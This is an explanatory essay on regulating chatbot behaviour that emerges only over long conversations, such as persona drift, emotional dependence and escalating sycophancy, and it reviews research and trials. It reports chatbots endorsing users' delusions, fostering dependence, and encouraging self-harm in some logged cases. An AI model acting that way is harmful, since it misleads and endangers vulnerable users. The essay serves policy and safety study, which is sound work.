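# Writing enforceable rules about chatbot behavior that emerges only across long conversations

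## Which chatbot behaviors appear only over a long conversation?

A chatbot is a program that converses in ordinary language. Most current chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, run on a large language model, a statistical system that has learned from a vast body of text to predict which words are likely to come next. People use chatbots to write, program and look things up, and many also talk to them about their lives. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from JCOTS, the technology commission of Virginia's legislature, cites Pew surveys in which about half of American adults used chatbots and 14% used them for companionship or emotional support. State legislators introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and 16 states had passed one by the end of July.

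Many of these bills address harms that can't be found in any single message. A user may come to depend on the chatbot. Safeguards that work on the first evening may fail after several hundred messages. The chatbot may call a user's suspicion understandable in March and fully endorse it by May. Developers and regulators mostly judge replies one at a time. To assess these harms, they would have to judge the whole conversation, which requires some understanding of how the software assembles it.

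### How a chatbot produces each reply

A turn is one user message and the chatbot's reply. A session is a continuous period of use, such as an evening's chat, and a single relationship with a chatbot can span hundreds of sessions. The conversation trajectory is the ordered sequence of turns, within one session or across many, judged as a whole. Most trajectories are short, so slow change can happen mainly in the few that are very long. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyzed chat histories donated by adult users of two companion apps, Character.AI and Replika. The median user's history had 47 messages, and the mean was 439. For histories with dates, the median was 2 sessions and the mean was about 28.

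The language model does not change during a conversation and retains nothing between replies. For each reply, the software sends it the conversation so far plus the new message, and the model generates a continuation. Anthropic's technical documentation page *Context windows* describes how each reply becomes part of the input for the next turn. By turn 50, the input includes the chatbot's 49 earlier replies, and their tone and claims help shape the fiftieth.

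The context window is the most text the model can take into account at once, measured in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Anthropic's largest windows hold a million tokens. Nguyen and colleagues found that messages were about 20 words long from the user and 38 from the companion. At those lengths, a million tokens is on the order of ten thousand turns. A product may give the model much less text, partly because OpenAI, for example, charges developers for the earlier turns again with each new reply. Once a conversation outgrows the available space, the software can drop the oldest turns or replace them with a summary. The model may then no longer receive something the user disclosed in the first week.

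Stored memory carries information from old sessions into new ones. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of notes, which the system wrote mostly when a user asked it to remember something. Since April 2025, a background process has also drawn on past chats and compiled notes without being asked. Memory gives the user a history with the chatbot. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) studied Reddit posts that a classifier had judged likely to come from teenagers, and it counts this "shared past" among the features that make a companion seem to reciprocate. Memory may also change what people reveal. In *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (2026), participants who felt that the system remembered them tended to disclose more in the following session.

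### A companion and a lonely teenager

A companion chatbot sustains a human-like relationship over many sessions. Suppose a fifteen-year-old has one. On Monday the teenager writes that nobody sat with them at lunch. On Tuesday the companion opens by asking whether today was any less lonely, and adds that it missed them. On Thursday, after a quarrel at home, the teenager writes that nobody understands, and the reply promises always to be there. On Saturday the teenager mentions having skipped a party, and the companion invites them to come back and talk whenever they like. The example adapts one by Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*

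A content check is software that scores a message against a list of forbidden material, such as sexual content or instructions for self-harm. The companion's three messages all pass, and they should, since a kind friend might write any of them. Real companions produce similar messages. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), which draws on users' accounts of their companions, quotes one companion's reply that included "you always have me" and cites one user who described receiving unprompted messages.

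After three months, the teenager may be bringing every hurt to the companion and none to a friend or parent. Another teenager, whose messages in the first week were the same, may have got through a bad term and used the chats to rehearse what to say to classmates. The first week's messages do not distinguish the two cases. Roeingh describes the regulatory question as moving from what the AI says to "what the interaction becomes", which depends partly on what happens offline.

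### Drift, dependence and escalating validation

Three patterns tend to run together in public discussion, and they differ in where the change takes place.

Drift is a change in a chatbot's behavior as the conversation lengthens. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) gave the example of ChatGPT, which might correctly point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent but, after many messages, give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. In a less serious example from *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), three models instructed to be cold grew warmer and more human-like over 100 turns. Researchers often speak of persona drift, which *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) defines as a gradual move away from the personality that the provider specified. Drift is therefore always judged against some statement of how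 the chatbot was meant to behave.

How far a model drifts depends on the conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked models' internal activity through simulated conversations of up to 15 turns and found marked drift in therapy-like and philosophical talks but little in coding. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models on much longer coding sessions and found substantial drift in some of them. Length may explain the difference, but the studies also measured different things, and *ContextEcho* used transcripts that another model had produced.

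Emotional dependence is a change in the user, who comes to rely on the chatbot for emotional support in a way that they cannot easily reduce or that displaces other people. It can develop without any drift in the chatbot's behavior; the teenager's companion could be as warm on the ninetieth day as on the first. Frequent use alone does not establish dependence. Namvarpour and colleagues point to research that instead examines negative consequences, loss of control and the displacement of activities the person values. Nguyen and colleagues distinguish reliance, which can be harmless, from overreliance, which is compulsive or exclusive, or erodes the user's autonomy, and they treat harm as a separate question. They found at least one behavior relevant to overreliance in 63.2% of the conversations they coded, and observable harm in 10.5%, so the first figure is not a count of injured users.

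Escalating validation is sycophancy that grows over a conversation because the user's and chatbot's messages reinforce each other. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define sycophancy as unjustified agreement or endorsement, which can also stay at a steady rate throughout a conversation. *CoMPASS* (2026), a test built around users' attachment to chatbots, describes a user expressing a little attachment, the model accepting it, and the user going slightly further in the next turn. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, found statistical signs of such mutual reinforcement in the chat logs of people who had developed delusions.

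Checking the facts in each reply would not necessarily stop a chatbot from leading a user into a false belief. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models a user who updates beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes and a chatbot that states only truths. The user can still spiral into a false belief, because the chatbot presents only truths that confirm the user's view. The result comes from a mathematical model, and real users reason less exactly, but it shows that a conversation can mislead without containing a false sentence.

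A rule has to say which of these patterns it addresses. A statute requiring chatbots to behave consistently throughout a conversation would cover the lapsed hotline referral but not the teenager's companion, which behaves consistently. A ban on fostering dependence might cover the companion, but it would miss the lapsed referral if that user felt no attachment to the chatbot. Both rules could miss the chatbot that endorses a user's theory about a neighbor more firmly every night, because the user may have plenty of friends and the chatbot may be agreeing with everything the user says, just as it did on the first day.

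Auditors also need different evidence for each behavior. To show drift, an auditor compares early and late replies with the intended conduct. This test can be run before release with a simulated user, which is a language model or script that plays the human. Showing dependence requires evidence about the person using the chatbot. To show escalating validation, the auditor needs both the user's messages and the chatbot's replies, because a chatbot that says "you're right" endorses far more once the user's claim has grown.

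### What an enforceable rule has to settle

Nobody could enforce "Chatbots must not make teenagers dependent" as it stands, though few would dispute the aim. An enforceable rule needs six elements.

| Element | What the rule must settle | For the teenager's companion |
|---|---|---|
| Defined subject | Which products, users and pattern it covers | Every chatbot that minors use for company, or only those sold as companions |
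| Measurable quantity | What an auditor counts or scores | For example, the share of sessions in which a reply discourages contact with other people |
| Threshold or standard | How much is too much | A fixed share, or what a reasonable provider would allow |
| Responsible party | Who answers for a breach | The company that trained the model, or the one that runs the app |
| Obtainable evidence | Which records an authority can get | Chat logs, stored memories, the provider's test results |
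| Sanction | What follows a breach | A fine, an order to change the product, or damages |

Even the first row is contentious. JCOTS defines a companion chatbot by its design and marketing, then concludes that the category makes little sense for policy because people also seek company from general-purpose chatbots. It cites a British government finding that only 5% of people who used AI for emotional support used a chatbot marketed for companionship.

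Dependence is even harder to quantify and find evidence for, because its most telling signs may hardly show in a chat log. Nguyen and colleagues looked for 14 behaviors, but found only five instances of users saying they had no need to talk to others and one of compulsive return to the chatbot. The language models they tried as detectors missed every instance of both.

Legislators can fill in the six elements with different types of rule. A design rule governs a product feature, such as a timed reminder or a limit on memory. An outcome standard forbids causing or risking a result, such as emotional dependence. A process duty requires the provider to assess, test, monitor, document and repair, whatever the result. The KIDS Act, which the European Commission proposed in September 2026, combines all three, according to Roeingh. Chatbots open to minors could not by default reuse information from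 earlier conversations. Providers would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". They would also have to assess risks before release, and all but small firms would have to monitor them afterwards.

Each type of rule has a different weakness. An inspector can verify that a chatbot's memory is off, but a companion chatbot without memory can still flatter a teenager for a whole evening. An outcome standard names the harm, but someone else has to decide what to measure and what threshold to set. A provider can complete every assessment required under a process duty and still release a product that isolates its users.

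### Why tests of single replies miss these patterns

The usual safety test sends a model one message with no history and scores the reply. This works for what *CompanionSim* (2026) calls "red light" cases, where the model should refuse a forbidden request. But isolation and overdependence can build up over many sessions without any such request. Anderson and colleagues note that families of people harmed by chatbots describe weeks of growing reliance, withdrawal and lost sleep, and rarely mention a single catastrophic reply. Message-by-message coding of the donated chats is consistent with these accounts, since only 9.8% of users' messages showed any behavior relevant to overreliance.

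A test without conversation history also omits the input that changes the reply. In *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), 6.99% of replies about medical matters were sycophantic in multi-turn conversations, compared with 2.53% in single-turn ones, although one of the models stayed below 1% in both. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) collected 229 real conversations in which the first violation of its design requirements came after the opening turn. The researchers selected them for that feature, so their number does not show how common such conversations are, but a test of opening replies alone would have passed all of them.

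Averaging over a conversation can also hide the pattern. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to play a troubled user in 20-turn conversations with two older OpenAI models, ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5. In the ordinary chat interface, both referred the user to outside help about equally often overall. ChatGPT-4o's referrals peaked at turn 4 and then declined, while ChatGPT-5's started low and climbed until near the end. A test of first replies would have favored ChatGPT-4o, and an average would have shown little difference. The simulated user's need for help presumably grew as the delusion deepened, which makes ChatGPT-5's trajectory the safer one.

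OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) acknowledges that the problem also extends across sessions, because a later conversation may appear benign without the warning signs from an earlier one. The company introduced short safety notes to carry those signs forward. The notes cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, but not emotional dependence.

Longer tests only partly close the gap. Conversations run to at most five turns in *EUDAIMONIA*, 12 in *CoMPASS* and 20 in the study by Kirgis and colleagues. The teenager and the companion would reach 20 turns within the first few evenings. Kirgis and colleagues also used temporary chats to keep one conversation from influencing the next, so they could not test the effects of stored memory.

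## Why does a chatbot's behavior change as a conversation goes on?

The language model itself usually stays the same during a conversation, so a change in the chatbot's behavior has to come from the text the model receives. That text grows to include the chatbot's own replies and any stored memories, so the provider's instructions make up a smaller share of it. The user's messages may also become more extreme. How the model responds depends on its training, which tends to favor agreement. Researchers have mostly tested these causes one at a time, and the evidence is better for some than for others.

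### Earlier replies as input

*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asked for code using one method of data analysis and three turns later asked for a different method. The model carried over a setting that belonged only to the old method, which caused a bug. When the researchers removed the earlier reply from the input, the model wrote correct code.

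The researchers call this context pollution. A model grader, which is a language model that scores replies against written criteria, found it in 104 of 729 replies by GPT-5.2, across 59 of 150 real conversations. To test whether the earlier replies or just the amount of text caused the errors, the researchers replaced those replies with unrelated passages of the same length and kept the user's messages. They tested the 96 flagged replies with the three most common types of error, and the grader found no errors in the new versions. Some of the 96 errors would probably have disappeared on any second attempt, so the true effect is likely smaller. The result is still evidence that the content of the earlier replies caused errors, because the input was just as long.

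Early mistakes also persist when a user explains a task gradually. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested this by splitting instructions into pieces and having a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. In one problem, the user first asks how long a boy needs to prepare for a snowball fight, and only later mentions that some of the snowballs melt. Across 15 models, average performance fell from about 90% with the full instruction to 65% with the pieces. The models guessed at missing details, answered too early and then relied on that answer.

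The reason for this loss is in dispute. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to a gap between what the user means and what the model infers, not to a lack of ability. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) reports that looking up documents does not remove the loss. When Huang and colleagues deleted the models' earlier replies from such conversations, part of the lost accuracy came back, so the models' own words explain some of the decline, at least in arithmetic problems. A model's endorsement of a user's theory about a neighbor enters its later input in the same way as a wrong guess about snowballs, but these experiments did not test conversations like the one about the neighbor.

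### Instructions and the trained character

Providers usually put their instructions at the start of the input. In 2024, Li and colleagues found that models lost an assigned persona within a few turns, and they attributed this to "attention decay". Attention is how a model weighs the parts of its input as it generates each word, and the weight on the opening instructions fell as the conversation continued.

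However, a chatbot's ordinary manner comes largely from training, and *The Assistant Axis* examined whether a chatbot can drift from that manner too. The researchers, several of them at Anthropic, had three openly available models play 275 characters, from consultant to ghost, and recorded the models' internal activity as long lists of numbers. They averaged the activity across the characters and subtracted that average from the default assistant's average. This gave them a direction, the "assistant axis", along which they could measure how far any later reply had moved from the default assistant.

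The researchers then changed the model's internal activity directly. In activation capping, software checks the reading on the axis while the model generates text and raises it to a fixed minimum whenever it falls below. This cut harmful replies to prompts that assign the model a dangerous persona by nearly 60%, with no loss on tests of ability. The researchers also replayed conversations that had gone wrong. One model had told a simulated user with growing delusions, "You're touching the edges of something real", but it hedged when the cap was applied. *Assistant axis*, Anthropic's summary of the research, reports that the cap also prevented a failure in which another model gradually took the role of a distressed user's romantic partner and then supported the user's hints at self-harm.

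These replays are good evidence that the internal shift contributes to the bad replies, but they are only a few case studies of older, mid-sized models. The remedy may also need separate tuning for each language, since *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) found that minimums set in English did not transfer.

The researchers conclude that a model's position on the axis depends more on the user's latest message than on where the model was before. The content of that message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply landed, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the reply had moved from the previous one. Requests for practical help brought a model back toward the assistant end of the axis. A user who confides something painful in every message would keep the model away from that end.

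### Why agreement grows

Developers train chatbots partly on people's choices between alternative replies. If people choose the more agreeable reply, the model learns to agree. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked for this preference in three large collections of such choices and found it weaker than the usual account suggests. In the collection with the strongest effect, the preferred reply was more agreeable 35.5% of the time and less agreeable 24.9% of the time. In another, the two figures were almost equal. Much of the preference appeared in cases where the user was right. But when users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, voters on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, favored agreement by 23 percentage points.

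Developers also use language models as judges during training, and a judge's instructions can accidentally reward agreement. The same researchers asked a model to write scoring criteria for values such as supportiveness. The criteria penalized replies that challenged users and rewarded those that "validate their views." After 1,000 training steps, a small model trained on 20 sets of such criteria agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% when the criteria favored the opposite values. The gap was 0.3 percentage points at step 10. The researchers picked values likely to produce the effect, so the experiment shows that it can happen, but not how much it matters in commercial chatbots.

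Training of this kind explains why a chatbot agrees, but not why it would agree more at turn 50 than at turn 1. One answer is that the user's claims grow while the chatbot's readiness to agree stays the same. *FIGS* (2026) describes a test in which pressure, flattery and new disclosures build over five user turns. Only 6% of the sycophancy failures came in the first reply and 31% came in the last, compared with 20% in each if they had been spread evenly. Because the later messages are also harder to resist, the test can't separate the effect of a longer history from that of a more insistent user.

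*Lost in Delusion* (2026) comes closer by comparing matched conversations in which a user's distress worsens, with and without a delusional story. While distress was mild, the delusional story made the models more likely to intervene. At the most dangerous stage, it made them less likely to intervene, especially the smaller open models. The smaller models detected distress about equally well in both versions, so they had not simply missed the signs. The paper describes a "narrative debt" that builds up as a model accepts the premise and leaves it less room to step outside the story.

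### How memory carries the pattern forward

With stored memory, even just a short profile of the user, a chatbot can be more agreeable from the first turn of a new session. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a message from an invented user, with or without a one-paragraph profile of that person. The profile raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini.

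The control conditions help isolate the cause. A profile of somebody else made little difference. A long conversation about science and coding slightly lowered inappropriate agreement, while a long personal conversation raised it by about 2 points. A rule that treated the number of turns as the hazard would therefore miss the more important factor, which is the content of those turns.

How a product builds its memory also affects sycophancy. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) found more sycophancy in systems that extract and store memories than in models that simply received the old chats, and traced much of the increase to the extraction step. One possible explanation is that extraction keeps the user's opinions but loses the doubts around them. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) linked memory profiles to more agreement overall but found no increase in Llama 4 Scout,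 possibly because that model built poor profiles.

### Measuring who influences whom

Most of this evidence comes from laboratory conversations, but *The Dynamics of Delusion*, by Mehta and colleagues, uses real chat logs from 19 people who developed delusions while using chatbots. Most of these participants came through a support group for people who felt chatbots had harmed them. The logs contain 390,447 messages, and at least ten participants mainly used GPT-4o.

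A language model labeled whether each message endorsed a delusion, meaning that it expressed apparent belief in something impossible or highly implausible. Jokes and fiction did not count. By this measure, 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' messages endorsed a delusion.

The researchers then modeled how each such message changes the odds of another. Influence can run from user to chatbot, from chatbot to user, and from each to its own later messages. For the chatbot's reply number $t$, the model is

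$$\text{log-odds}_t = \alpha + \beta_{\text{user}}\,z_{\text{user},t} + \beta_{\text{self}}\,z_{\text{self},t}, \qquad z_t = e^{-\lambda}\,(z_{t-1} + u_t)$$

$\alpha$ sets the baseline, and $u_t$ is the number of new delusional messages from one source since the last reply. $z$ is a running total of these messages that fades at rate $\lambda$, and $\beta$ sets its weight. A matching equation covers the user's messages. Influence can therefore build up whenever new delusional messages arrive before the old ones have faded.

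| Influence | Strength ($\beta$) | Half-life, in messages | Average accumulated influence (log-odds) | Messages with odds raised at least 7.4 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 3.2% |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 | 0.8% |
| User on self | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 | 2.8% |
| Chatbot on self | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 | 25.8% |

With the average estimates in the equation, a chatbot's reply has about a 7% chance of endorsing a delusion when there are no recent delusional messages. One delusional message from the user raises that to about 21%, but the effect has almost disappeared two replies later. After a long run of replies that all endorse delusions, the next reply has about an 81% chance of doing so too, even if the user has stopped saying anything delusional. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel because it keeps a delusion going after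 the user starts it.

That is the basis for their finding that the chatbot's consistency with its own earlier messages is the strongest influence. Per message, though, users' influence on their own later messages was almost as strong and lasted almost as long. The chatbot's total influence on itself is much higher largely because it endorsed delusions nearly twice as often as users did, so more of its messages could influence later ones.

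### What the statistics show about cause

The study also tested whether chatbots only echo their users. The statistical model fit the data much worse when the chatbot's influence on the user was removed, so the chatbot's messages helped predict what the user would write next, beyond what the user's own history predicted. Statisticians call this Granger causality. It shows that one thing regularly precedes another and helps predict it, which could be because the first causes the second or because a third factor causes both.

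Other factors could plausibly explain this pattern. A user might ask the chatbot to continue a story about its awakening and then type only "go on". The labels would show a run of delusional replies with no delusional prompting, and the model would attribute the replies to the chatbot's self-influence even though the user had requested them. Stored memory or a provider's instructions could have a similar effect. The labels are also imperfect, since human raters disagreed with the labeling model on about a quarter of the chatbot messages it flagged. The labeling model read each message together with the three before it, so one delusional reply could have made a borderline reply after it look delusional too.

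The sample also limits the findings. All 19 people had been through a delusional episode, and without a comparison group the study can't show how often the same dynamics end without harm. The authors say a controlled experiment on people would be unethical, but researchers can experiment on the chatbot's side of the exchange. Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) did this in *DelusionEval* by replaying real transcripts to newer models. When they put 350 earlier messages before a conversation, the models' rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

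Here the researchers controlled the conversation history, so the case for a causal effect is much stronger. But the added messages came from both the user and the chatbot. After the team adjusted for how often the chatbot had already behaved in the same way, each further 100 messages still added about 4 points to the rate of delusional replies but had no detectable effect on sycophancy. The chatbot's earlier conduct is therefore unlikely to fully explain the rise in delusional replies. Together with the filler experiment by Huang and colleagues, this evidence supports the narrower claim that a chatbot's earlier replies affect its later ones, rather than the full flywheel account. It is still uncertain how much those earlier replies contribute to real delusional spirals.

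### What OpenAI has acknowledged and changed

OpenAI said publicly on August 26, 2025 that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and that "as the back-and-forth grows, parts of the model's safety training may degrade". The company did not say why.

A week later, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that ChatGPT would pass sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. It later reported in *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* that it had trained its model to recognize distress better and de-escalate, and had expanded access to crisis hotlines.

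In May 2026, OpenAI announced that it had trained ChatGPT to pick up warning signs that emerge gradually in long conversations. It reported that safe responses in long test conversations had improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. It didn't give the rates before and after, so an outsider can't tell how often the model still fails. The announcement covers danger signs from the user, but not how ChatGPT behaves after it has given a bad reply.

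### A duty to recover

That omission matters for rule-making because a rule that only forbids bad replies requires nothing further once one has occurred, even though the reply stays in the input and makes further ones more likely. Mehta and colleagues point out that some bad replies are inevitable with billions of messages a week, and they recommend testing whether a chatbot can recover from one. A legislator could require that test. An auditor would place a reply that endorses a false belief in the conversation history and check whether the chatbot continues to endorse the belief.

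Providers could probably meet such a duty. Moore and colleagues found that GPT-4o produced delusional replies 50.3% of the time and the newer GPT-5.4 only 15.6% on the same replayed transcripts, which contained many harmful replies. The provider also decides how much of the chatbot's past output goes back into the model. Huang and colleagues found that replacing old replies with one-sentence summaries often preserved or improved answer quality, though they tested work such as coding and writing, and a summary could itself repeat a false belief. Because the provider has this control, it can't attribute the whole course of the conversation to the user, even if the user introduced the delusion.

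Recovery is harder to define. Flatly contradicting a delusion often fails, and Mehta and colleagues did not study what happened after chatbots corrected themselves. A rule could reasonably require the chatbot to stop endorsing the belief, but there is little basis yet for prescribing what it should say instead. The duty to avoid bad replies would also have to remain, because a single answer about suicide can do harm that no later reply can undo. Neither duty would help the teenager with the companion much, whose messages contain no obvious error to recover from.

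## What does prolonged use do to people, and how strong is the evidence?

The case for regulating the teenager's companion chatbot depends on how months of use affect the teenager, and experiments on the chatbot alone can't measure that. The best evidence comes from randomized trials, in which researchers assign people to different chatbots at random so that the groups differ at the start only by chance. Trials lasting a few weeks have found that some chatbots make people more attached to them, with little or no change in average loneliness or mental health. Far worse outcomes appear in the chat logs of people who say a chatbot harmed them, but researchers can't tell from those logs how common such harm is.

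### Trials that assigned a chatbot

For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks. They assigned each person to type, talk with a neutral voice or talk with a more engaging one, and to discuss personal subjects, impersonal subjects or whatever they chose. They then measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

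The first version of the paper, from March 2025, reported some differences between these groups. The revised version reports no significant effect of any assigned condition. People who chose to use the chatbot more ended up worse off, whichever group they were in, but because the extra use wasn't assigned, the trial can't show that it was the cause. It also can't show whether people would have been better off without a chatbot, because everyone in the trial used one.

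*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial that varied the chatbot's warmth. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% finished. The researchers made five versions of an openly available model by shifting its internal activity by fixed amounts, which made it more or less inclined to befriend the user. The warmest version joked, claimed feelings and experiences of its own and showed an interest in the user's life, while the coldest was formal and distant. The researchers also randomly assigned participants to discuss either personal matters or British politics, with a model that either could or could not draw on earlier chats.

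Participants filled in standard questionnaires on loneliness, social connection, depression, anxiety and general well-being before and after the month. The researchers combined the answers into one score for emotional health and another for social health, and reported differences in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores spread. A change of 0.1 standard deviations would move someone in the middle of the group past about 4 of every 100 others. The difference between the warm and cold versions was 0.00 for emotional health (95% confidence interval -0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 for social health (-0.02 to 0.10). Because these intervals are narrow, the trial is fairly strong evidence that, for ordinary adults having short daily chats, a month with a warmer chatbot changes average mental health very little in either direction.

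The topic of conversation mattered slightly more. People who discussed personal matters finished with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations below that of people who discussed politics. A comparison with a separate group of 1,506 people who had only one conversation suggests that the politics group's emotional health improved while the personal group's did not change. That comparison is weaker because people were not randomly assigned to the two studies.

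Users of the warm versions did show more attachment. On scales from 0 to 100, they scored 6 points higher on sadness when conversations ended, 10 points higher on feeling understood and 6 points higher on wanting AI companionship in future. At the same time, their enjoyment faded. The warm versions' lead in how engaging people found them fell from 11 points at the start to 4 by the twentieth session. Kirk and colleagues compare this to a pattern from addiction research, in which people go on wanting something that they like less and less.

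They found that pattern in 23.0% of participants, and estimated that one additional person would develop it for every 23 who used a warm chatbot instead of a cold one. For warm chatbots and personal conversations together, the figure was one in 11. They call these estimates the "number needed to harm", a term from epidemiology, but someone could fit the pattern and still be well. The classification rests on how each person's ratings moved over four weeks, and much of the average rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot.

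Giving the chatbot access to earlier chats made almost no difference to participants' health or enjoyment, although they clearly noticed it. Kirk and colleagues suggest that a warm manner may already make people feel remembered. Participants rated the warm versions as more personalized even when those versions had no access to past chats.

Both trials compared one chatbot with another, but *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) compared a companion chatbot with word games. Its 183 participants used one or the other daily for 21 days. The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. With about 90 people in each group, the trial could have detected a large effect on loneliness but would probably have missed one of 0.1 standard deviations. According to a summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and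 Caregiving Targets* (2026), the word games were more habit-forming than the chatbot when the researchers checked four weeks later. People who wanted company tended to see the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it that way reported larger effects on their dealings with other people.

### A trial that took AI away

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead studied what happens when people stop using AI. Between May and July 2026 they paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, some for 14 days and the others for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the researchers checked each person's ChatGPT history for lapses.

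Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group. That group also saw more people in person and felt better supported. Two weeks after the ban ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. Mood and broader well-being did not change significantly at either point.

Few of these people were using ChatGPT for company. Productivity was the most frequent purpose for 84.4% of them, and only 3.2% of the conversations collected were about relationships or personal reflection. Some participants wrote that during the ban they asked relatives or colleagues for things they would normally have asked the chatbot for, such as a recipe. If that explains the result, a chatbot can take the place of other people even when the user has no emotional bond with it, and a law that covers only companion chatbots would not address the effect.

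The finding needs to be replicated. Participants knew which group they were in, and the two-week group could earn a bonus of $80. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group, although the results remained similar when the researchers adjusted for this. They had also designed the trial to detect an effect three times as large as the one they found, and estimates that only just reach statistical significance tend to be too high. At follow-up, the two-week group was still less lonely, even though the usage records that participants shared showed no significant difference between the groups by then. Two weeks without AI may have started social habits that lasted, or people may have answered according to what they thought the study was about.

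The entry rules probably kept out the users who matter most for a rule about dependence. Every participant had agreed to give up AI in exchange for $40 a week, and someone who couldn't bear to lose the chatbot would likely refuse that offer.

### Relief from loneliness

Other experiments have found benefits. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) reviews work in which talking to an AI companion temporarily reduced loneliness, particularly when users felt heard. It also cites structured chatbot mental health programs that reduced anxiety and improved well-being, especially for people who were lonelier or had less support. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) describes the relief as a drop in "state loneliness", meaning how lonely a person feels at that moment. It cites other research linking heavy, dependent use to less human contact and more loneliness.

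These results are compatible, because a chatbot can improve people's mood for a short time without making them better off in the long run. Kirk and colleagues measured mood immediately before and after every conversation. The warm versions raised it by about 2.5 points more than the cold ones, but the improvement shrank over the weeks and did not show up in the final health scores. Anderson and colleagues cite a similar result, in which people readily took advice from chatbots but their well-being did not improve.

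The relief is a reason for legislators to be careful with bans, since the people who gain most from a companion chatbot in the short term may be those with nobody else to talk to. It also limits what a provider can prove with satisfaction ratings, because a rating collected at the end of a chat reflects the lift in mood but not what happens over the following month.

### Chat logs from people who were harmed

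If a chatbot seriously harmed one user in 10,000, a trial with 2,028 participants would most likely miss it. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) therefore collected the logs of 19 people with delusions who had reported psychological harm from a chatbot, or whose families had. One of the 19 died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. Mehta and colleagues used the same logs for their model of mutual influence, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

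Some participants answered a survey that the researchers advertised from September 2025 to January 2026. Others came through a support organization, the Human Line Project, or through journalists, whose reporting had confirmed some of the real-life events in the logs. The researchers read the logs, drew up 28 codes for things a message might do, such as express romantic interest or claim that the chatbot is sentient, and used a language model to apply the codes to 391,562 messages. On a sample of 560, the model matched the majority of human raters 77.9% of the time, which is roughly as consistent as the raters were with one another. Reliability varied widely by code, and the model agreed with people barely more often than chance on whether a chatbot had misrepresented its own abilities.

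The logs contain failures that any content check should catch. Users expressed suicidal thoughts in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or helped with self-harm in 9.9%. Among chats where the researchers could identify the model, most were with GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced.

Moore and colleagues also examined what correlates with conversation length. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages at the same relative position. Conversations also continued for longer after the chatbot claimed to be sentient. A chatbot's declarations of love may well keep people talking, but the same pattern could appear if users who express romantic interest already want a long conversation, even if the chatbot's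 words have no effect. The analysis did not test whether the chatbot's behavior got worse as conversations went on.

The study selected people who had been harmed, and all of them had delusions, so researchers cannot use the sample to calculate how many users come to harm or after how many hours the risk begins. All 19 people received messages in which the chatbot misrepresented its sentience or its abilities, but a great many users who came to no harm may have received such messages too. To find out whether this behavior raises the risk, researchers would need logs from similar people who used chatbots just as much and stayed well. Moore and colleagues recommend that companies give independent researchers data on borderline cases as well as confirmed ones, which would provide part of that comparison.

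The logs show that severe cases exist and record what the chatbots wrote, which may be enough evidence for some rules. JCOTS found little evidence of cause and effect that would hold across the population, but still recommended legislation, arguing that the extreme harms need mitigation and that companies have shown too little commitment to voluntarily confirming safety.

### Why heavy users who fare worse don't settle the question

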